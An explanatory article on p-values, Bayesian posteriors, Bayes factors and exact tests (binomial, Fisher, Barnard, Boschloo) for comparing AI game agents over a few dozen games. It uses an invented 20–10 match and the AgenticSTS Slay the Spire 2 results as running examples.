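# P-values, posterior probabilities and intervals when AI agents are compared over a few dozen games

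## Few games, two designs and two meanings of probability

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about something unobserved from limited observations, and comparing two game-playing AI agents is one of its simpler cases. An agent here is any program that plays a game by itself, such as a small neural network trained for that one game or a large language model (LLM) that reads a description of the position and replies with a move. Developers change an agent and count the new version's wins to find out whether it beats a baseline, which may be the old version or some other point of comparison. They want to know the win rate θ (theta), the share of games an agent would win in the long run under fixed conditions, but they only have a count from a few dozen games. Frequentist and Bayesian statistics are two ways of drawing conclusions about θ from that count.

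Suppose an agent plays 30 games against a baseline, wins 20 and loses 10. (The match is invented.) Is the agent better?

A frequentist starts from a null hypothesis, which is the hypothesis being tested. Here it is that the two are equally strong, so θ is 0.5. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A one-sided p-value counts only results that favour the agent as extreme, and here it is 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If equally lopsided defeats also count, the p-value is two-sided and rises to 0.099, which is above the threshold.

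A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the win rate before the games, and updates it to a posterior, the distribution after them. With a uniform prior, which treats every win rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior probability that the agent is the better player (its probability of superiority) is 0.965, which looks like strong support. Bayesians also use the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, averaged over each hypothesis's prior. The Bayes factor for "the two differ by some unspecified amount" against "the two are exactly equal" is 1.15. A value of 1 would favour neither hypothesis, so this is close to no evidence of a difference.

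All four figures are correct, and all four come from the same 20 wins and 10 losses.

### Why the samples are small

More games would settle most of this, and some agents can play them very quickly. Slay the Spire 2 is a single-player card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting through three acts; one playthrough, or run, takes several hundred decisions. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) trained small networks that need 21 to 27 milliseconds per decision on one processor core, and tested them on 12,800 games at the highest difficulty. They also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra on 11 games. It took a median of 13.7 seconds per decision, about 500 to 650 times as long. The networks won 8.05 percent of their games, and Astra won none.

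A real data set from the same game can be compared with the invented match. In *AgenticSTS* (July 2026), Cheng, Jiang and colleagues built an LLM agent that receives a freshly assembled prompt at each decision. The prompt has separate layers, including game rules, summaries of earlier runs, and short strategy guides they call skills, so the researchers can switch a layer off to test its effect. They compared five versions of the agent at the lowest difficulty and counted the first ten completed games of each. The median run took about 80 minutes, so fifty runs of that length would take about 67 hours. The version with neither memory nor skills won 3 of 10 games, and all three versions with skills won 6 of 10.

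Cheng and colleagues call the doubling from 3 wins to 6 "directional rather than statistically decisive", and report a p-value of about 0.37 from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two counts. A second reason for caution is that the version that won 3 games also had a barer prompt than the versions with skills. A fifth version, with the fuller prompt but no skills, won 4 of 10, so the skills by themselves are associated with a rise from 4 wins to 6. When the results are pooled, the versions with skills won 18 of 30 games and those without won 7 of 20, which still gives a p-value of about 0.15.

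Ten games per condition is ordinary in this field. Cheng and colleagues put the usual range at 3 to 25, with 3 trials for the Minecraft agent Voyager and 10 to 25 per task in the game benchmark BALROG. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) bases its Connect Four win rates on 10 games per model and opponent. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) ran each model 25 times on each of six arcade-style games, with five runs on each of five levels. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 12 LLM agents play ten three-player board games, such as Splendor and Carcassonne, and each agent appeared 12 times per game. Even over all 120 appearances per agent, the two leading agents differed by 0.2 percentage points in the share of opponents they outranked, with a 95 percent interval from −8.6 to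 9.3.

Luck makes each of these games weaker evidence than it might seem. In Slay the Spire 2, the cards, enemies and events vary so much from run to run that a player can win after choosing badly or lose after choosing well (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026, *AlphaDefect*).

### Head-to-head and two-arm designs

The invented match has a head-to-head design, in which the agent plays the baseline directly and its win rate is compared with a fixed value, 0.5. AgenticSTS has a two-arm design, in which the agent and the baseline play the same game separately and their win rates, both unknown, are compared. A two-arm design can also have each of them play a common opponent. A single-player game allows only the two-arm design. Because the agent plays against the game itself, a win rate is the only available measure of strength, as Chen and colleagues note.

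A two-arm comparison leaves more uncertainty for the same number of games. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between an observed share of wins and the true win rate. For a share p̂ from n games it is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which for 20 wins in 30 gives 0.086. If the agent and the baseline each play 30 games against some third player, and the agent wins 20 and the baseline 15, the observed advantage is still one sixth, now from twice as many games. But chance now affects both shares, so their squared standard errors add, and the standard error of the difference is 0.125. Bringing it back down to about 0.089 takes 60 games on each side, 120 in all. For AgenticSTS, with ten games on each side, the observed gap is 0.30 and its standard error is 0.21.

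Chess programmers, who constantly test new versions of their engines, call this the factor of four. In the TalkChess forum thread *obvious/easy move*, bob, Don and michiguel argued over whether it was real. The derivation that won the argument is the one above in other symbols. It shows that 1,000 games of the new version against the old measure the difference as precisely as 2,000 games of each against outside opponents. Don pointed out that a developer can reuse the old version's results in the next comparison, so over repeated comparisons the factor falls towards two. Another contributor, Álvaro Begué, warned that if the old version was lucky in its 2,000 games, every later change will look like a step backwards.

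The design that needs fewer games also has a weakness. The contributor who posts as bob objected that matches between a program and its predecessor exaggerate the difference, compared with results against a varied field. Playing more games would not fix this, because a head-to-head match measures the win rate for only one pairing, and a θ of 0.67 applies only to that pairing.

### The binomial model and the likelihood

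Both schools describe the match with the same formula. If an agent with win rate θ plays n games, the probability that it wins exactly k of them is

P(k wins in n games | θ) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the vertical bar reads "given". This is the binomial model. It holds if every game ends in a win or a loss, θ is the same in every game, no game's result affects another's, and the number of games did not depend on how they were going. Real matches can break every one of these assumptions, the independence of the games perhaps most easily.

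With the data held at 20 wins in 30, the formula becomes a function of θ alone, called the likelihood:

| Win rate θ | Probability of exactly 20 wins in 30 games |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.028 |
| 0.6 | 0.115 |
| 0.67 | 0.153 |
| 0.8 | 0.035 |

The likelihood peaks at the observed share, two thirds, where the result is about five and a half times as probable as it is at 0.5. That ratio slightly overstates the evidence in the agent's favor, because nobody picked two thirds before the games. The right-hand column gives the probability of the result at each supposed win rate, not the probability of the win rate itself, so its entries need not add up to 1.

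The last row of the table helps explain the puzzling Bayes factor. A win rate of 0.8 fits the result only slightly better than 0.5 does, and rates of 0.3 or 0.95 fit far worse. Averaged over every win rate from 0 to 1, the probability of 20 wins is only 0.032, against 0.028 under exact equality. The average is this low because the hypothesis of "some unspecified difference" includes many win rates, most of which fit badly.

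The formula also gives an agent with the small networks' win rate of 8.05 percent about a 40 percent chance of losing 11 games out of 11. Astra's 11 straight losses rule out a strong player, but they don't distinguish Astra from those networks.

### Probability as frequency and as degree of belief

Frequentists and Bayesians disagree about what can have a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes several views, two of which matter most in statistics.

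On the frequency view, a probability is the share of trials that would have a given outcome if the trials went on without end. An agent's win rate, in this sense, is the share of games it would win in an endless series. The share in the trials that took place can't be the probability, because a coin tossed once would then have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1. Nobody will play an endless series, but the share does become stable in long ones. For example, Chen and colleagues' agents won 645 of 866 runs on a public livestream, where their earlier test results implied 642.5.

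A frequency requires repeated trials, but the agent has a single fixed win rate, which either exceeds 0.5 or does not. A strict frequentist therefore assigns no probability to "the agent is better" and assigns probabilities only to results, assuming some hypothesis is true. For example, the 0.049 means that if two equal players played many 30-game matches, the player named in advance would win 20 or more games in about one match in twenty.

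On the other view, a probability is a person's degree of confidence. The statistician Bruno de Finetti tied it to betting. Someone who gives "the agent is better" a probability of 0.965 regards 96.5 cents as the fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays one dollar if the agent is better. The usual defence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that anyone whose degrees of confidence break the rules of probability will accept some set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The rules govern how a person's beliefs fit together and how they change with evidence. They place very few limits on the beliefs a person starts with, which is why a Bayesian has to choose a prior and why critics attack the choice.

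The change with evidence follows Bayes' rule:

P(θ | data) = P(data | θ) × P(θ) / P(data)

The posterior is the likelihood times the prior, rescaled so that the total is 1. If an observer is sure that the agent's win rate is either 0.5 or 0.6 and thinks the two equally likely, then after 20 wins in 30 games the probability of 0.6 is 0.115 / (0.115 + 0.028), or 0.80. An observer who used the same likelihoods but gave 0.6 a prior probability of only 0.1, perhaps because most changes to this agent have achieved nothing, would end at 0.31.

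A Bayesian analysis of a match normally uses both meanings of probability. θ remains a long-run frequency, and belief comes in as uncertainty about its value. The two meanings are connected by what the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle. Under this principle, someone who knows that the objective chance of an event is 0.6, and has no other inside information, should be 60 percent confident that it will happen. This is why a Bayesian can use the binomial formula unchanged.

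### Three questions about one match

The figures for the 20–10 match look contradictory only as long as they seem to be answers to a single question. There are at least three:

- How surprising are the data if the agent is no better than the baseline?
- How probable is it that the agent is better?
- What should be done?

A p-value measures how surprising the game results would be if the agents were equally strong, and computing it requires no prior. A prior is needed to compute the probability that one agent is stronger than the other, given those results.

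The statistician Richard Royall proposed a similar division, into what to believe, how to act, and how to interpret data as evidence. His question about evidence differs slightly from the question about surprise, because he measured evidence by comparing the likelihoods of two stated hypotheses. For 0.6 against 0.5, the match gives a ratio of about 4. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a critical post on the blog Error Statistics, grants that many statisticians and philosophers have adopted Royall's division, but finds it sensible only "at first".

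What to do depends on the consequences of each possible mistake, which win counts don't measure. A developer who already has the AgenticSTS skill guides and can switch them on at almost no cost has enough reason to do so at 6 wins against 3. A researcher who wants to publish the claim that such guides make agents stronger would do better to run more games than to rely on the same twenty.

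## How a p-value is computed from wins and losses

### The exact binomial test

The one-sided p-value for the 20–10 match is the probability that an agent with a win rate of exactly 0.5 would win 20 or more of 30 games. At that win rate, every sequence of 30 wins and losses has the same probability, 1 in 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion), so the p-value is the number of sequences with 20 or more wins divided by 2³⁰. The number of sequences with exactly k wins is C(30, k) = 30! / (k! (30 − k)!), the first factor in the binomial formula.

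| Wins | Sequences | Probability | Probability of this many or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30,045,015 | 0.0280 | 0.0494 |
| 21 | 14,307,150 | 0.0133 | 0.0214 |
| 22 | 5,852,925 | 0.0055 | 0.0081 |
| 23 | 2,035,800 | 0.0019 | 0.0026 |
| 24 to 30 | 768,212 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

The sequences add up to 53,009,102, and dividing by 2³⁰ gives 0.0494. This calculation is the exact binomial test. The two-sided version also counts 10 wins or fewer. At a win rate of 0.5 the two tails are equally likely, so its p-value is double, 0.0987.

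The sum includes the probabilities of 21 to 30 wins, although none of those results happened, because any single result is improbable in a long match. Two equal players who play 1,000 games finish exactly level only about 2.5 percent of the time, yet a 500–500 score is not evidence against equality. A result counts against the null hypothesis when it is far from what the hypothesis predicts, so the sum covers the observed result and every more extreme one.

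The null hypothesis "no better than the baseline" also covers win rates below 0.5. The calculation uses 0.5 because it is the hardest of these rates to rule out. At a win rate of 0.4, the probability of 20 or more wins would be 0.003.

Researchers also use the test on agents that never play each other. *Endpoint Replay* (2026), a paper on how learning agents store past experience, compares agents on 12 Atari games with 10 random seeds each, which gives 120 pairs of scores. The researchers drop the ties, count the pairs in which agent X scored higher than agent Y, and compute the one-sided p-value, assuming X has a 0.5 chance of scoring higher in each remaining pair.

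The test can also use a null value other than 0.5. In *AgenticPosesRanker* (Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill, 2026), an LLM agent chose the most plausible position of a small molecule in a protein from a list of candidates, and it was right in 5 of 10 cases. A random choice would be right 7.7 percent of the time, and a one-sided exact test against that rate gives a p-value of about 0.0005. But the baseline, a conventional scoring program, was also right in 5 of the 10, because the researchers had picked the cases that way. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis used in the calculation, which here was random choice.

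### Discreteness and the mid-p-value

Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, call a p-value valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value is at or below any level α is at most α. A developer who announces an improvement only when a valid p-value is 0.05 or less will therefore raise a false alarm in at most 5 percent of matches between equal players. The exact binomial test gives valid p-values. Despite its name, its false-alarm rate at this threshold is usually below 5 percent rather than exactly 5 percent, because wins come in whole numbers.

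With 30 games, the one-sided p-value jumps from 0.0494 at 20 wins to 0.0214 at 21, and the two-sided p-value jumps from 0.0987 to 0.0428. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level is therefore significant only with at least 21 wins or 21 losses, and its real error rate is about 4.3 percent. The gap between the real error rate and 5 percent changes erratically with the number of games. A one-sided test has a real error rate of 4.9 percent over 30 games, but over 31 games the threshold rises from 20 wins to 21 and the rate drops to 3.5 percent. Over four games the rate is zero, because even four straight wins have a one-sided p-value of 0.0625.

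The mid-p-value reduces this problem by counting only half the probability of the observed result. For the match it is 0.0214 + 0.0280/2 = 0.0354, or 0.0708 two-sided. If the null hypothesis is true, ordinary p-values from win counts average a little over 0.5, and the halving brings the average to exactly 0.5, as Howard (1998) notes in *The 2 × 2 Table*. When the null win rate is 0.5, the mid-p-value equals the ordinary p-value for 21 wins in 31 games, so it in effect adds one more game and counts it as a win for the agent.

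The mid-p-value is not strictly valid, because a test that uses it can produce false positives more often than its threshold allows. In a ten-game match, 8 wins have an ordinary one-sided p-value of 0.0547 and a mid-p-value of 0.0327. A developer who applies the 0.05 threshold to mid-p-values will accept 8 wins as an improvement, although a player with a win rate of 0.5 wins 8 or more games out of ten 5.5 percent of the time. A 30-game match doesn't have this problem, because both kinds of p-value fall below 0.05 at the same number of wins.

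Many statisticians accept that trade. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) studied it for paired results, such as when an agent and a baseline play the same random seeds, in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. McNemar's exact test leaves out the seeds on which both win or both lose and runs the binomial test at 0.5 on the others. Fagerland and colleagues concluded that the mid-p version is better than the exact one.

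### Fisher's exact test

In AgenticSTS, the null hypothesis is that the agent has the same win rate with skills as without. The probability of a gap as wide as 6 wins to 3 depends on that shared rate, which is unknown.

The statistician Ronald Fisher avoided this problem by taking the total number of wins as given. Together, the two versions won 9 of their 20 games. If they are equally strong, those 9 wins are equally likely to fall on any 9 of the 20 games, whatever the common win rate. There are C(20, 9) = 167,960 ways to place them, and C(10, a) × C(10, 9 − a) of these give the version with skills exactly a wins. Its number of wins therefore follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing balls from an urn without putting them back.

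| Wins with skills | Wins without | Ways |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 25,200 |
| 7 | 2 | 5,400 |
| 8 | 1 | 450 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 |

The four rows add up to 31,060, so the one-sided p-value is 31,060 / 167,960 = 0.185. With ten games on each side, the distribution is symmetric, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.370, as Cheng and colleagues report. When the two sides have played different numbers of games, the two-sided p-value can depend on how it is defined. One version of the test doubles the probability in the smaller tail. The more common version, which Fay and Hunsberger identify as the default in the statistics programs R and SAS, adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more probable than the one observed.

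Researchers often choose Fisher's test because their counts are small. *Even More Deception* (2026) compares LLM agents with different objectives in a hidden-role game, with 30 games per condition. It uses Fisher's test because one team won fewer than five games in a few conditions.

Discreteness affects this test more than it affects the binomial test. When the total is fixed at 9 wins, the two-sided p-value jumps from 0.370 for a 6–3 split to 0.070 for 7–2 and 0.005 for 8–1. If both versions had a win rate of 0.5 and played ten games each, a two-sided Fisher test at the 5 percent level would raise a false alarm only about 1.3 percent of the time. With three games each, as in the Voyager trials, even a result of 3 wins to 0 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10.

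### Tests that leave the total free

The oldest rival is Karl Pearson's chi-square test. In this case it amounts to dividing the observed gap by its standard error under the null hypothesis:

z = (0.6 − 0.3) / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/10 + 1/10)) = 1.35

where 0.45 is the pooled share of wins, 9 out of 20. The smooth bell curve then gives a two-sided p-value of 0.178, less than half of Fisher's. The curve is only an approximation to the jagged distribution of whole wins, and a common rule of thumb advises against it when the expected number of wins on either side is below 5. Here it is 4.5. The statistician Frank Yates proposed a correction that moves each count half a win towards its expected value, which raises the p-value to 0.369. The correction was meant to imitate Fisher's test, so anyone who finds Fisher's test too cautious will have the same complaint about Yates's version. The uncorrected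 figure has a defence of its own, since Camilli (1995), in *The Relationship Between Fisher's Exact Test and Pearson's Chi-Square Test*, found that it closely approximates a Bayesian probability in all but very lopsided tables.

Unconditional tests are also guaranteed to be valid, but they don't fix the total number of wins. If each agent plays ten games, there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible results. The analyst ranks them by how strongly they suggest a difference, assumes a win rate shared by both agents, and adds up the probabilities of every result ranked at least as high as the observed one. Because the shared rate is unknown, the analyst repeats the sum for every rate from 0 to 1 and reports the largest sum as the p-value.

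Unconditional tests differ in how they rank the results. George Barnard introduced the approach in the 1940s. Software versions of Barnard's test usually rank by the chi-square statistic, though his own ranking was more elaborate. R. D. Boschloo's test, from 1970, ranks by Fisher's p-value. For 6 wins against 3, the two rankings differ only over a few lopsided results, such as 2 wins against none, and both tests reach their largest sum at a common win rate of 0.5.

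| Test on 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 0.185 | 0.370 |
| Chi-square with Yates's correction | 0.184 | 0.369 |
| Barnard's test (chi-square ranking) | 0.132 | 0.263 |
| Boschloo's test | 0.132 | 0.263 |
| Fisher's test, mid-p-value | 0.110 | 0.220 |
| Chi-square, uncorrected | 0.089 | 0.178 |

Fisher's 0.185 and Boschloo's 0.132 differ because the total number of wins can be odd or even. If the two versions win 9 games in all, the gap between them must be odd, and the observed gap of 3 takes up a large share of the probability. If they win 10 in all, a gap of 3 is impossible, and only gaps of 4 or more are at least as extreme, with a one-sided probability of 0.089. An unconditional test such as Boschloo's averages over all possible totals, and the even totals lower the average.

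Boschloo's p-value is never larger than Fisher's, so his test detects real differences at least as often, with the same guarantee against false alarms. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a study of how people change their minds, uses Barnard's test for its greater power. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) uses an optimiser to choose which results count as significant, maximising average power while keeping the guarantee against false alarms.

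In small samples, however, the p-value from an unconditional test can rise when an extra success goes to the group that is already ahead. In one example from Fay and Hunsberger, 5 successes in 9 trials against 7 in 7 give a two-sided p-value of 0.0496. One more success in the second group, making it 8 in 8, raises the p-value to 0.0510, so the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level.

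The choice of test changes little for AgenticSTS, since all six p-values are far above 0.05. It matters more for the pooled comparison of 18 wins in 30 games against 7 in 20, where Fisher's test gives 0.148 and the uncorrected chi-square test gives 0.083.

### The dispute over fixing the total

Fisher's test is the right one for the experiment he designed it for. A woman claimed that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. In Fisher's design, she knew how many cups there were of each kind, so the number she would label "milk first" was fixed before she drank any. Cheng and colleagues fixed the number of games for each version at ten, but they did not fix the number of wins, which turned out to be nine.

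Andrew Gelman, in *What is the Bayesian counterpart to the so-called Fisher exact test?*, considers this a fatal flaw. He knows of no study apart from the tea tasting that fixed both totals in advance, and calls the test "an exact solution to a problem you'll never see". A reader offered a real case, a lawsuit over discriminatory layoffs, where the company's size and make-up are fixed and so is the number of people it has to dismiss. Gelman replied that such an unusual example only supported his point.

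Defenders of Fisher's test argue that a result should be compared only with imaginary repetitions of the experiment that have the same total number of wins, even if nobody fixed that total in advance. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to decide whether to play 10 games or 100, and ends up playing 10. Nobody would judge the result by averaging over the 100-game matches that might have been played. The number of games affects how informative the match is, but it is no evidence about which version is better, so the analyst takes it as given. Fisher and Yates held that the total number of wins should be treated in nearly the same way. If two versions win 0 or 20 of their 20 games between them, the comparison is uninformative, and if they win about half, it can be quite informative, but the total alone gives hardly any indication of which version is stronger. In the AgenticSTS case, if both versions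 had a win rate of 0.5, a gap of 3 or more wins would appear in 26 percent of all repetitions and in 37 percent of those with 9 wins in total, and the defenders would use the second figure.

Howard's example casts doubt on "hardly any". With groups of 18 and 12 and a total of 10 successes, an observer who starts out undecided about which group has the higher success rate and learns only these totals should move from 50 to 59 percent in favour of one of them. Howard considers that shift more than negligible. The objection is much weaker when both sides play the same number of games, as in AgenticSTS, because swapping the labels of the two versions then leaves the totals unchanged. An undecided observer who hears "9 wins in 20 games" therefore remains at exactly 50 percent.

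Fisher had another defence that doesn't depend on the total being uninformative. It uses a strict null hypothesis, under which each of the 20 games would have ended the same way with or without the skills. There would then have been 9 wins however the researchers had assigned the games to the two versions, so the total is fixed and only the assignment is left to chance. This defence requires random assignment, though, and any conclusion is about those 20 games, not the long-run win rate.

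The other main objection is the loss of power. Joseph Berkson argued in a 1978 paper, *In Dispraise of the Exact Test*, that a test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent and a much lower real one misses differences it should find. Yates answered in 1984 that this is mostly a complaint about fixed thresholds, and that the loss largely disappears if researchers report the p-value itself instead of "significant" or "not significant". Yates is right about the verdicts, but two valid tests would still give a reader of the AgenticSTS paper different p-values, 0.37 and 0.26.

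Barnard, who had started the unconditional approach, later sided with Fisher and defended conditional tests in a reply to Berkson. Most of those who discussed Yates's paper agreed with him, but several later papers argued the opposite, and in 1998 Howard still called the dispute unsettled.

The choice between conditional and unconditional tests makes only a modest practical difference to someone comparing agents. Both kinds keep the false alarm rate at or below the stated level when each side plays a number of games fixed in advance, so a developer who chooses Boschloo's test before the games gains power without losing that protection. Fay and Hunsberger recommend conditional tests for speed and unconditional ones for power. When a strict guarantee isn't vital, they suggest the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which often gives a result close to the unconditional one. No defender of either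 kind would accept running all six tests and reporting the smallest p-value.

### One-sided or two-sided

A one-sided test suits a developer who will adopt a new version only if it is better, and will keep the old one if the new one is equal or worse. The only possible false alarm is then adopting a version that is no better. Only results in the new version's favour can cause that, so bad results for the new version don't belong in the sum. In *SFT-TA*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used such a test, a one-sided exact binomial, for a system of LLM agents that finds themes in interview transcripts. A language model compared the system's output with a baseline's, and they tested whether the system won more than half of the comparisons.

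A one-sided test for improvement is often unsuitable in research, because a change that makes an agent worse is also a finding. Cheng and colleagues took the skills and run summaries they had built from games played by Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave them to two other models. Qwen 3.6's average game score rose by 84.5 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell by 18.1 percent. With five runs per condition, either change could be luck, but nobody could have ruled out harm beforehand, and a one-sided test for improvement could not have detected it.

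The argument also requires the developer to choose the side before seeing any games. A developer who waits for the result and then tests whichever side is ahead would report either a 20–10 win as evidence of improvement or a 10–20 loss as evidence of decline, with a p-value of 0.049 in both cases. Equal players produce a result at least that lopsided, in one direction or the other, 9.9 percent of the time, which is twice the reported p-value. The one-sided p-value in this match is half the two-sided one, just small enough to fall under 0.05, and a reader usually can't tell when the developer chose the side. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by specifying the direction in advance. The benchmark has AI agents take psychology experiments in a web browser and checks for 39 patterns that human participants reliably show, each with its own test and expected direction.

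Howard repeats an argument from the statistician John Pratt that one-sided p-values are legitimate even without a direction chosen in advance. Pratt remarked that it "is utter heresy according to orthodox dogma". Suppose that after every 30-game match an analyst announces "the agent is better" at 20 or more wins, "the baseline is better" at 10 or fewer, and "not enough data" otherwise. If the agent is slightly worse, only the first announcement would be false, and its probability is below 4.94 percent. If the agent is slightly better, only the second would be false, and the same limit applies. So the analyst makes a false announcement less than 4.94 percent of the time, even without choosing a direction in advance.

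This works only if the two players can't be exactly equal. If they are, both announcements are false and the error rate goes back to 9.9 percent. Exact equality is unlikely between two separately trained networks, but it is quite possible between an agent with a strategy guide it never retrieves and the same agent without the guide.

Fay and Hunsberger also treat most two-sided tests as a choice among three possible conclusions, but by default they give each direction half of the allowed error rate. Under that rule, claiming that the agent is better requires a one-sided p-value of 0.025 or less, which is equivalent to a two-sided p-value of 0.05 or less. The 20–10 match does not meet that threshold. If a paper reports the win count along with its p-value, readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

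### What a p-value is not

The probability that the agent is no better than the baseline depends on the prior as well as the match result, so a p-value of 0.049 does not mean that this probability is 4.9 percent. Because their priors differed, the two observers in the previous section gave equality probabilities of 0.20 and 0.69 after seeing the same match with the same p-value.

The same confusion leads people to say that a p-value is the probability that chance produced the result. The calculation assumes that only chance separates the two players, so its result can't be the probability that this assumption is true. *The Effect of Visual Noise on The Completion of Security Critical Tasks* (2014) makes this mistake in an appendix explaining its statistical tools, where it describes p as the probability "of the two samplings being from the same population". The study goes on to use Barnard's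 test, so even people who choose a test carefully can misread its output.

A p-value depends on both the size of an advantage and the number of games, so it does not measure size alone. Five wins in 5 games have a one-sided p-value of 0.031, 20 in 30 have 0.049, 59 in 100 have 0.044, and 527 in 1,000 have 0.047. These p-values are similar, but the observed win shares range from 100 percent down to 52.7 percent. Yi and colleagues added a separate size requirement and claimed a reliable gain only above 70 wins in 100 comparisons, although 59 would have given a one-sided p-value below 0.05 in a single test.

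A large p-value is just as ambiguous, so the 0.37 for AgenticSTS does not show that the skills make no difference. If each version had played 30 games and won the same share of them, 18 wins against 9, the observed advantage would still be 30 percentage points, but the uncorrected chi-square test would give 0.02 instead of 0.18.

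## What a result near the 0.05 line supports

The 20–10 match has a one-sided p-value of 0.049, just under 0.05, and a two-sided p-value of 0.099. Many researchers would call the second figure "marginally significant". What that phrase can mean depends on the purpose of a p-value, which the founders of modern testing disagreed about.

### Graded evidence and fixed error rates

Ronald Fisher read a p-value as a measure of the evidence against a null hypothesis. Smaller values are stronger evidence, with no threshold at which evidence begins. He suggested 0.05 as a convenient point for taking notice of a result, but he considered an effect established only when repeated experiments kept producing it. On this reading, p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same result.

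Around 1930, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a theory of tests as rules for choosing between two actions. Before the match, a developer decides how many games to play and how many wins are enough to adopt a new version, and these choices determine how often the rule will be wrong. A developer who requires at least 20 wins in 30 games will adopt 4.9 percent of versions that are exactly as strong as the baseline and reject 71 percent of versions with a true win rate of 60 percent. These error rates describe the rule over many matches. Under this rule, the developer adopts the new version whether it wins 20 games or 28, and rejects it if it wins 19.

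Calling a result "marginally significant" combines a fixed threshold with the idea of degrees of evidence, in which a narrow miss counts for more than a wide one. An analyst who claims the error rate of a 0.05 threshold but also counts near misses as findings will exceed that rate. In a 30-game match, accepting two-sided p-values up to 0.10 means accepting 20 or more wins by either player. Equal players produce such a score 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for a score that meets the 0.05 threshold. An analyst who reports a p-value of 0.099 without claiming an error rate does not have this problem.

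CogArena, a benchmark of psychology experiments by Fernandez and colleagues, gives an agent 1 point for a behavioural pattern that is significant in the expected direction, half a point if the direction is right but the result is not significant, and nothing otherwise. If the same scheme scored a 30-game match with a one-sided exact test, an agent no better than the baseline would average 0.24 points, because it would finish narrowly ahead, with 16 to 19 wins, in 38 percent of matches. Half credit for non-significant results is harmless as long as readers know what score chance alone would produce, and Fernandez and colleagues publish the score of an agent that responds at random.

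### How often researchers use the phrase

In *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, Pritschet, Powell and Horne (2016) examined the language of more than 1,500 articles from cognitive, developmental and social psychology journals. They found that the phrase "marginally significant" had become much more common over four decades. In a passage quoted by the Association for Psychological Science in *Rise in Reporting p-Values as "Marginally Significant"*, they asked whether psychologists had adopted "a graded, Fisherian interpretation of p values" or had merely become laxer.

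*The Prevalence of Marginally Significant Results in Psychology Over Time* (Olsson-Collentine, van Assen and Hartgerink, 2019) covers a much larger sample of 44,200 articles, published between 1985 and 2016 in 70 American Psychological Association journals. A program extracted 42,504 p-values above 0.05 and up to 0.10, then searched the 200 characters on either side of each for words beginning with "margin" or "approach". Almost 40 percent of the p-values had such a word nearby, ranging from 30 percent in clinical psychology to 45 percent in organizational psychology.

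The share did not rise in any of the nine disciplines, and in most of them it fell. Pritschet and colleagues had counted articles with at least one "marginal" result, and articles had come to contain more p-values, so an article became more likely to include one even if researchers' habits stayed the same. The 40 percent is probably too low, because the search covered only two words. The statistician Matthew Hankins has collected 508 ways of describing a near miss, and only 77 of them contain either word. One that contains neither is "flirting with conventional levels of significance", quoted by the British Psychological Society.

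Olsson-Collentine and colleagues recommend dropping the phrase "marginally significant". They consider p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 weak evidence, and they argue that because most researchers start with an unstated threshold of 0.05, using the phrase amounts to changing the threshold afterwards. They still want such results published. A match between two agents can easily be reported without the phrase, for example as "20 wins, 10 losses, two-sided p = 0.099".

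### The debate about the threshold

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) was the American Statistical Association's first official position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Two of its six principles bear on marginal results. One is that scientific conclusions and business decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The other is that a p-value close to 0.05 is, on its own, weak evidence against the null hypothesis. The drafters argued at length over the wording of the latter, which is understandable because the strength of the evidence depends on what the null hypothesis is compared with.

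A 2019 editorial in one of the association's journals went further and recommended that researchers stop using "p < 0.05" and "statistically significant". Some readers might have taken this for official policy, so the ASA's president, Karen Kafadar, convened a task force. The resulting *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021) defends p-values and significance tests as important tools when researchers apply them properly. The task force writes that "thresholds are helpful when actions are required" and that anyone who needs one should base it on the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision.

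Others wanted to lower the universal threshold. In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) proposed 0.005 instead of 0.05 for claims of new discoveries. In *We Should Redefine Statistical Significance*, published by the Center for Open Science, they propose calling results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". Part of their evidence came from a project that repeated about a hundred psychology experiments. Of the original findings with p-values below 0.005, 23 out of 47 were significant at 0.05 again, compared with 11 out of 45 of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

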